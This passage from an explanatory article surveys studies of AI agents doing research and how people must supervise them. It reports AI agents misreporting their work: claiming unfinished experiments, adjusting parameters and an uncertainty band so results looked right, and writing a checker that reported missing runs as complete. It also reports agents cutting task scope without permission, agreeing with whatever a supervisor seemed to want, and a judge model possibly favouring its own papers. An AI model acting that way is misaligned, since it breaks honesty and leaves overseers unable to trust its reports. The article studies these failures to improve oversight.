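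Finally, Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation and asked GPT and Gemini to check them. The models caught one another's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. Agreement among all three was a good sign, but Schwartz still went through the calculations and found a few in which all three had missed terms. None of the models could correctly apply a standard procedure for removing infinite terms and the constants that come with them, so they left in a log(4π) that should have been removed.

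| Error | What exposed it | What had failed to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the first stage skipped | Comparing the finished tasks with the plan | Claude's statement that it was ready to move on |
| Formulas in the draft that differed from the notes | Going through the notes file by file | Claude's own drafting from those notes |
| Parameters adjusted to make plots match | A question about one suspicious term | Plots that agreed with the simulation |
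| Altered uncertainty band | Schwartz's closer examination of the work | Asking Claude to look for mistakes |
| Wrong central formula | Hours of checking by an expert | Schwartz's first look, and Claude's own reviews |
| Bugs in equations and code | Standard tests that Schwartz named | Verification that Claude designed |
| Terms missing from a few calculations | Schwartz's own reading | Agreement among three models |

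Schwartz recommends telling an agent to check again until it finds nothing new, because Claude tended to stop after finding one error. This helped with small mistakes but didn't catch the altered band. But after Schwartz had pressed Claude on a point for a while, it tended to give the answer Schwartz seemed to want, even without justification. A supervisor who reveals the expected answer may therefore mistake the agent's agreement for confirmation.

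Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but arXiv's rules did not allow it. The acknowledgements instead credit Claude with all the calculations and describe Schwartz as "fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity of this paper". Schwartz also published an account of the checks, so in this case readers can see the basis for that statement.

The project required heavy supervision, with more than 110 drafts, but Schwartz estimates that the calculation would have taken three to five months without AI, roughly 6 to 11 times as long. This is one expert's report on one project, published by the company that makes Claude, and it can include only the errors that Schwartz found.

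### Do newer agents need less supervision?

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents newer than Opus 4.5, which is now more than a year old, on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed at least one follow-up to their own work that they would consider worth publishing and believed nobody had published. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a list of the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents had no time limit, and the harness restarted an agent up to five times if the agent judged its own work incomplete.

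The scientists also made 112 edits to correct the task descriptions, which Claude Opus 5 had drafted along with the grading rules. One draft stated that, in the original paper, a certain quantity rose with the model's prediction error. A scientist added that this held only when the training had penalised that quantity. Without the correction, every agent would have started from a misreading of that paper.

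The nine agents wrote 135 papers. Lee and colleagues graded each on integrity (whether its claims matched the code and records), completeness, and whether it met the scientist's criteria for success. No paper met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Many papers had more than one fault.

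A paper fails the integrity check if it breaks a single rule. If meeting 90% of the rules were enough, 31 papers would pass and 104 would still fail, so the check's strictness does not explain most of the failures.

| Agent | Integrity rules met | Papers meeting every integrity rule | Other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 0 of 15 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0 of 15 | 67% |
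| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 | 84% |

The newest models from both companies did much better on integrity than their predecessors. A supervisor of GPT-6 Astra can therefore expect fewer false claims than Schwartz encountered, though about one paper in four still contained a violation. The models improved less on the scientific conditions, and none of the 135 papers met all of the scientist's criteria for success. These agents worked alone, so the results show what a supervisor would still have to catch, but not how good the papers would have been with a person's help.

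Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 58 of them (91%), the agent was too lenient in checking its own work, either treating a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement or accepting a result despite evidence against it. In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of trying another approach. In 21 runs, it reduced the scope of the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

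In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the launch script included them at only one. Claude then wrote a program to check whether every experiment had finished, using the list in the launch script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed the missing runs, as it revealed the seven tasks Claude skipped in Schwartz's project.

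A long run doesn't indicate thorough work either. Lee and colleagues compared different papers by the same agent and found no meaningful link between how long a run took and the share of conditions it met.

### When the judge is also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 papers, including its own 15, which received the best scores. It may have favoured its own work, since Anthropic found that one of its models graded slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written the work. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra grade each paper four times and took the majority verdict, counting ties as failures. This reduces random variation but would not remove a consistent bias.

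Lee and colleagues also compared the judge with human experts who had written the original papers. Each expert read three anonymous follow-ups in random order and commented on them. The researchers split these comments into separate points and looked for the judge's verdict on each.

| What the experts commented on | Points raised | Points the grading rules covered | Agreement on covered points |
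|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The percentages are averages across papers. They support using the judge to check conditions that scientists wrote down in advance, but give much weaker support for using it to decide whether a paper is good science. In one case, the judge gave a paper credit for engaging with earlier methods because it included comparisons with several of them. The expert objected that the comparisons never explained why the new method was designed as it was.

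This test starts from the experts' criticisms, so it is better at revealing faults the judge missed than faults it reported that weren't there. It also can't show whether the judge, GPT-6 Astra, is too lenient on its own papers, because all the papers came from Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lee and colleagues also tested consistency by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of the papers and Opus 5.5 for 57.7%, so the team chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge.

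Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who used the same benchmark to study misattributed numbers, tried a second judge on a sample of the papers. It ranked the agents in the same order when they were grouped by developer, but it passed twice as many papers. If that held for the whole benchmark, 42 papers would pass the integrity check and 93 would fail, instead of 114.

No paper met every condition, including GPT-6 Astra's own. Favouritism cannot explain this, because it would have raised GPT-6 Astra's scores. But it might have contributed to GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 papers to 6. The most direct test would be for the same scientists to grade GPT-6 Astra's papers blind.

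### What agents do with criticism

The agents in *Into the Unknown* knew in advance what a successful paper required. In open research, agents also have to decide what evidence would settle the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, without giving them access to the papers. An author of each paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

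One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is working with data unlike what it has seen. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credit, computing power for experiments, and five days, which the researchers extended to six.

The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the paper on detection scored 1 ("Strong Reject"). Both agents spent less than half of their credit.

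The agents could handle the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and wrote up their results, with no technical help except a fix for a bug in the harness. Both reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

The agents misinterpreted their first experiments. They tested promising ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and abandoned them when the results were poor. The agent working on detection rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. From these failures it concluded that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The experiments supported only the much narrower finding that those six approaches had failed under the conditions the agent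 had tried.

The agent's reviewer had made the same objection. Each agent could send its draft to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its last review of the detection paper pointed out that a negative result for six hand-designed measures did not show that nothing else would work. The agent kept its approach and added qualifications to the text.

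The agents ran some of the experiments that reviewers asked for, and one of these overturned the main claim of the personas paper. But they generally responded to criticism of a project's foundations by narrowing their claims until the paper was accurate but of little interest. They treated serious objections as about equal to minor ones. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, and in their final reports both agents mentioned its favourable verdict on early drafts.

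A supervisor can easily use the critical reviews, which are already among the run's files, to check whether the agent answered each serious objection with a new experiment or only changed the wording. Neither paper deserved acceptance, so Kirgis and colleagues caution that the AI reviewers may simply have rejected everything. A reviewer that always objects can still raise points worth following up, but its rejection doesn't show that a paper is bad.

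Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. In Into the Unknown, every paper by Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check, but that check counts any mismatch between a paper and its records, whatever the cause, so the two findings need not conflict. In the shadow evaluations, helper agents misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

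The evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing. A repeat of the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness had many of the same problems, including experiments too small to support a conclusion. This agent did find real data to work with, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

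### Judging results from the report instead of the logs

In an earlier project, Trehan and Chopra (2026) traced false claims of success to the files the agents consulted. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes their four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with as little human help as possible. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated the results, while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

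Three attempts failed. In one, the training program was slow and hit time limits after completing only 1% of its steps. The agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the method it was supposed to test with a simpler one, so its later measurements could not have answered the original question. In another, the agent tested its hypothesis even though its baseline, the standard method used for comparison, performed 95% below published results. A supervisor who compared the baseline with those results would have known to stop.

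The agents often declared success when the results were plainly broken. Trehan and Chopra found that the evaluating agent had relied on report files written during the experiments without examining the raw logs. They recommend checking raw data, with ordinary software where possible.

The fourth attempt led to a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author. The conference also accepted 47 of the 253 other valid submissions. Three AI reviewers gave the paper 4, 6 and 4 out of 6, and a human expert gave it 4. The paper passed the organisers' audit of its code.

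Even in this project, people helped select the idea, noticed degenerate output that the agents had missed, and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft. Trehan and Chopra nevertheless put AI's share of the execution and writing at 95% or more. The small human share can include the decisions that keep a paper from being wrong. The study covers only four ideas and models from 2025, and its failure types come from the researchers' observations, so it cannot establish how common each type is.

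### A thousand economics papers

From January to April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich called Autonomous Policy Evaluation used AI to write 1,000 papers on the effects of taxes, subsidies and other policies. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes *The Economist*'s report that the project's leaders checked the papers with an AI verifier and found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of the severe errors invalidated a paper's main result.

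These counts are only as accurate as the verifier. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors different AI verifiers could find in such papers. By February 2026, the best models missed one error in six, down from more than two in three about 18 months earlier. In July, one model found 99% of the errors in a test with a single error per paper. Verifiers did worse when a paper contained several errors, as most real papers with serious problems probably do. Their confidence scores were also too unreliable for a supervisor to use in deciding which papers a person could skip.

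The figure of 842 would be too low if the verifier missed errors and too high if it raised false alarms. The 99% relates only to missed errors. Someone would still have to confirm a flagged error before acting on it.

*The Economist* also arranged a check of human work. Refine, a company that verifies research, randomly selected 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models examined the papers, and a human reviewer looked through the results for serious errors. The check raised 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, and one paper in ten had at least one serious error.

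These results don't show that agents make serious errors eight times as often as economists, because the two checks used different verifiers, and "severe" in one may not mean the same as "grave" in the other. A human reviewer looked at the serious errors in the journal papers, which had also survived peer review at the most selective journals in the field. The project's papers had been through no comparable selection. A fair comparison would run the same verifier on both kinds of paper without revealing who wrote them, and would include papers that journals had rejected. The eightfold gap is wide enough that agents might well still do worse in that comparison, but how much worse is unknown.

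The project also ran a tournament in which an AI model judged whole papers in pairs. According to *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), published human papers won 82.9% of their matches against the project's papers. *The Economist* reports that most of the difference lay in the ideas rather than the execution. The execution could still be flawed, because a judge that compares finished papers can miss a fault in the data or code. The reviewers of Schwartz's draft might have missed one too if they had seen only its plots.

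Finding a flaw may also be harder for a model than confirming one. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), the economist Alexis Akira Toda asked three models to check the main results of published papers with errors that Toda already knew about, and challenged their answers as needed. Cowen quotes Toda's conclusion that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably replace the person who locates it. Schwartz's central formula fits this pattern, since Claude repaired it quickly once Schwartz had said which part was wrong. Toda chose papers that would be easy to ask about. The models are also no longer the newest, so the division of labour may already be shifting.

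### Where light supervision was enough

Agents have also produced good research with much less supervision. In the clearest cases, people could recognise a correct result without relying on the agent's account.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms. A person supplies the problem as code, with a way to score solutions. The agent runs unattended, keeping the candidates that score highest and building new ones from them. AlphaEvolve has helped design Google's computer chips and solve open mathematical problems. The supervisor must choose the score carefully, because the agent will optimise whatever the score measures, but does not need to follow the agent's reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues list similar successes in AI research, including agents that sped up the training of a small language model more than people had.

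In mathematics, Google DeepMind's Aletheia paired a model that writes proofs with another that checks them for flaws, using ordinary language instead of a formal proof checker. It solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a challenge that mathematicians set in February 2026. The mathematicians could evaluate each proof from the text alone, without knowing how the agent had found it.

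In experimental science, people can test an agent's conclusions in the laboratory without having to trust its reasons. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. Google DeepMind presents the case as a success for its own product, and five drugs are too few to show that the agent generally chooses better. The company also warns that such tests are slow and expensive, so agents can now propose ideas much faster than laboratories can test them.

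An agent's results can also be checked against published ones. Schwartz later worked with two economists, Andrews and Shapiro, on a system that reruns the calculations behind existing papers. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) reports the results of applying it to 4,452 sets of data and code that economists had released with their articles. For each calculation, the system could compare its output with the printed number. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. In 496 articles, it found a way to run a calculation more than ten times as fast with similar or greater accuracy, which is also easy to confirm by running both versions.

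A discrepancy may be the AI's error or the original researchers'. Cowen's excerpt from *The Economist* describes a study in which AI tried to reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. The AI and the researchers were about equally responsible for the discrepancies. With better models, the researchers were responsible for a larger share.

The system also proposed extensions of the original analysis for 923 articles. Here it had no printed number to compare with, so a person would have to judge whether the new result was right and worth having. The same project can therefore need very different amounts of supervision from one part to the next. (Schwartz worked on it as a contractor for Anthropic, which did not endorse the results.)

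Some research consists of many small judgements that anyone can check against the source. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, had Claude read the acknowledgements of 11,718 economics working papers and record whether each one thanked a research assistant. The share of papers that thanked one fell from 40% before the release of ChatGPT to 37% after. A supervisor can check any entry in a minute by opening the paper, so checking a random sample gives a good estimate of the error rate. ChatGPT also repeated the study independently, which would catch many errors but could miss acknowledgements that both models misread.

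The fall was harder to interpret, because authors may be hiring fewer assistants or may have changed whom they thank. Wallsten discusses both possibilities and accepts sole responsibility for any errors. Looking up more acknowledgements could make the 37% figure more accurate, but it could not distinguish between these explanations.

In *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, the economist Jason Furman presents five papers that Claude produced from short prompts, each in a single run without human intervention. The system records its analysis plan before it sees the results, sends the draft to simulated referees, and checks every number, quotation and citation against its source. One paper studies 182 US counties and finds no detectable change in household electricity prices after the first data centre opened.

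Furman's checks address several faults in Schwartz's first draft, such as numbers that do not match their source and choices made to improve a plot. A paper with a wrong central assumption could still pass them. Furman labels the papers as unverified, warns that they may contain mistakes and says they do not represent Furman's own views. Schwartz spent two weeks checking Claude's work and was willing to sign it.
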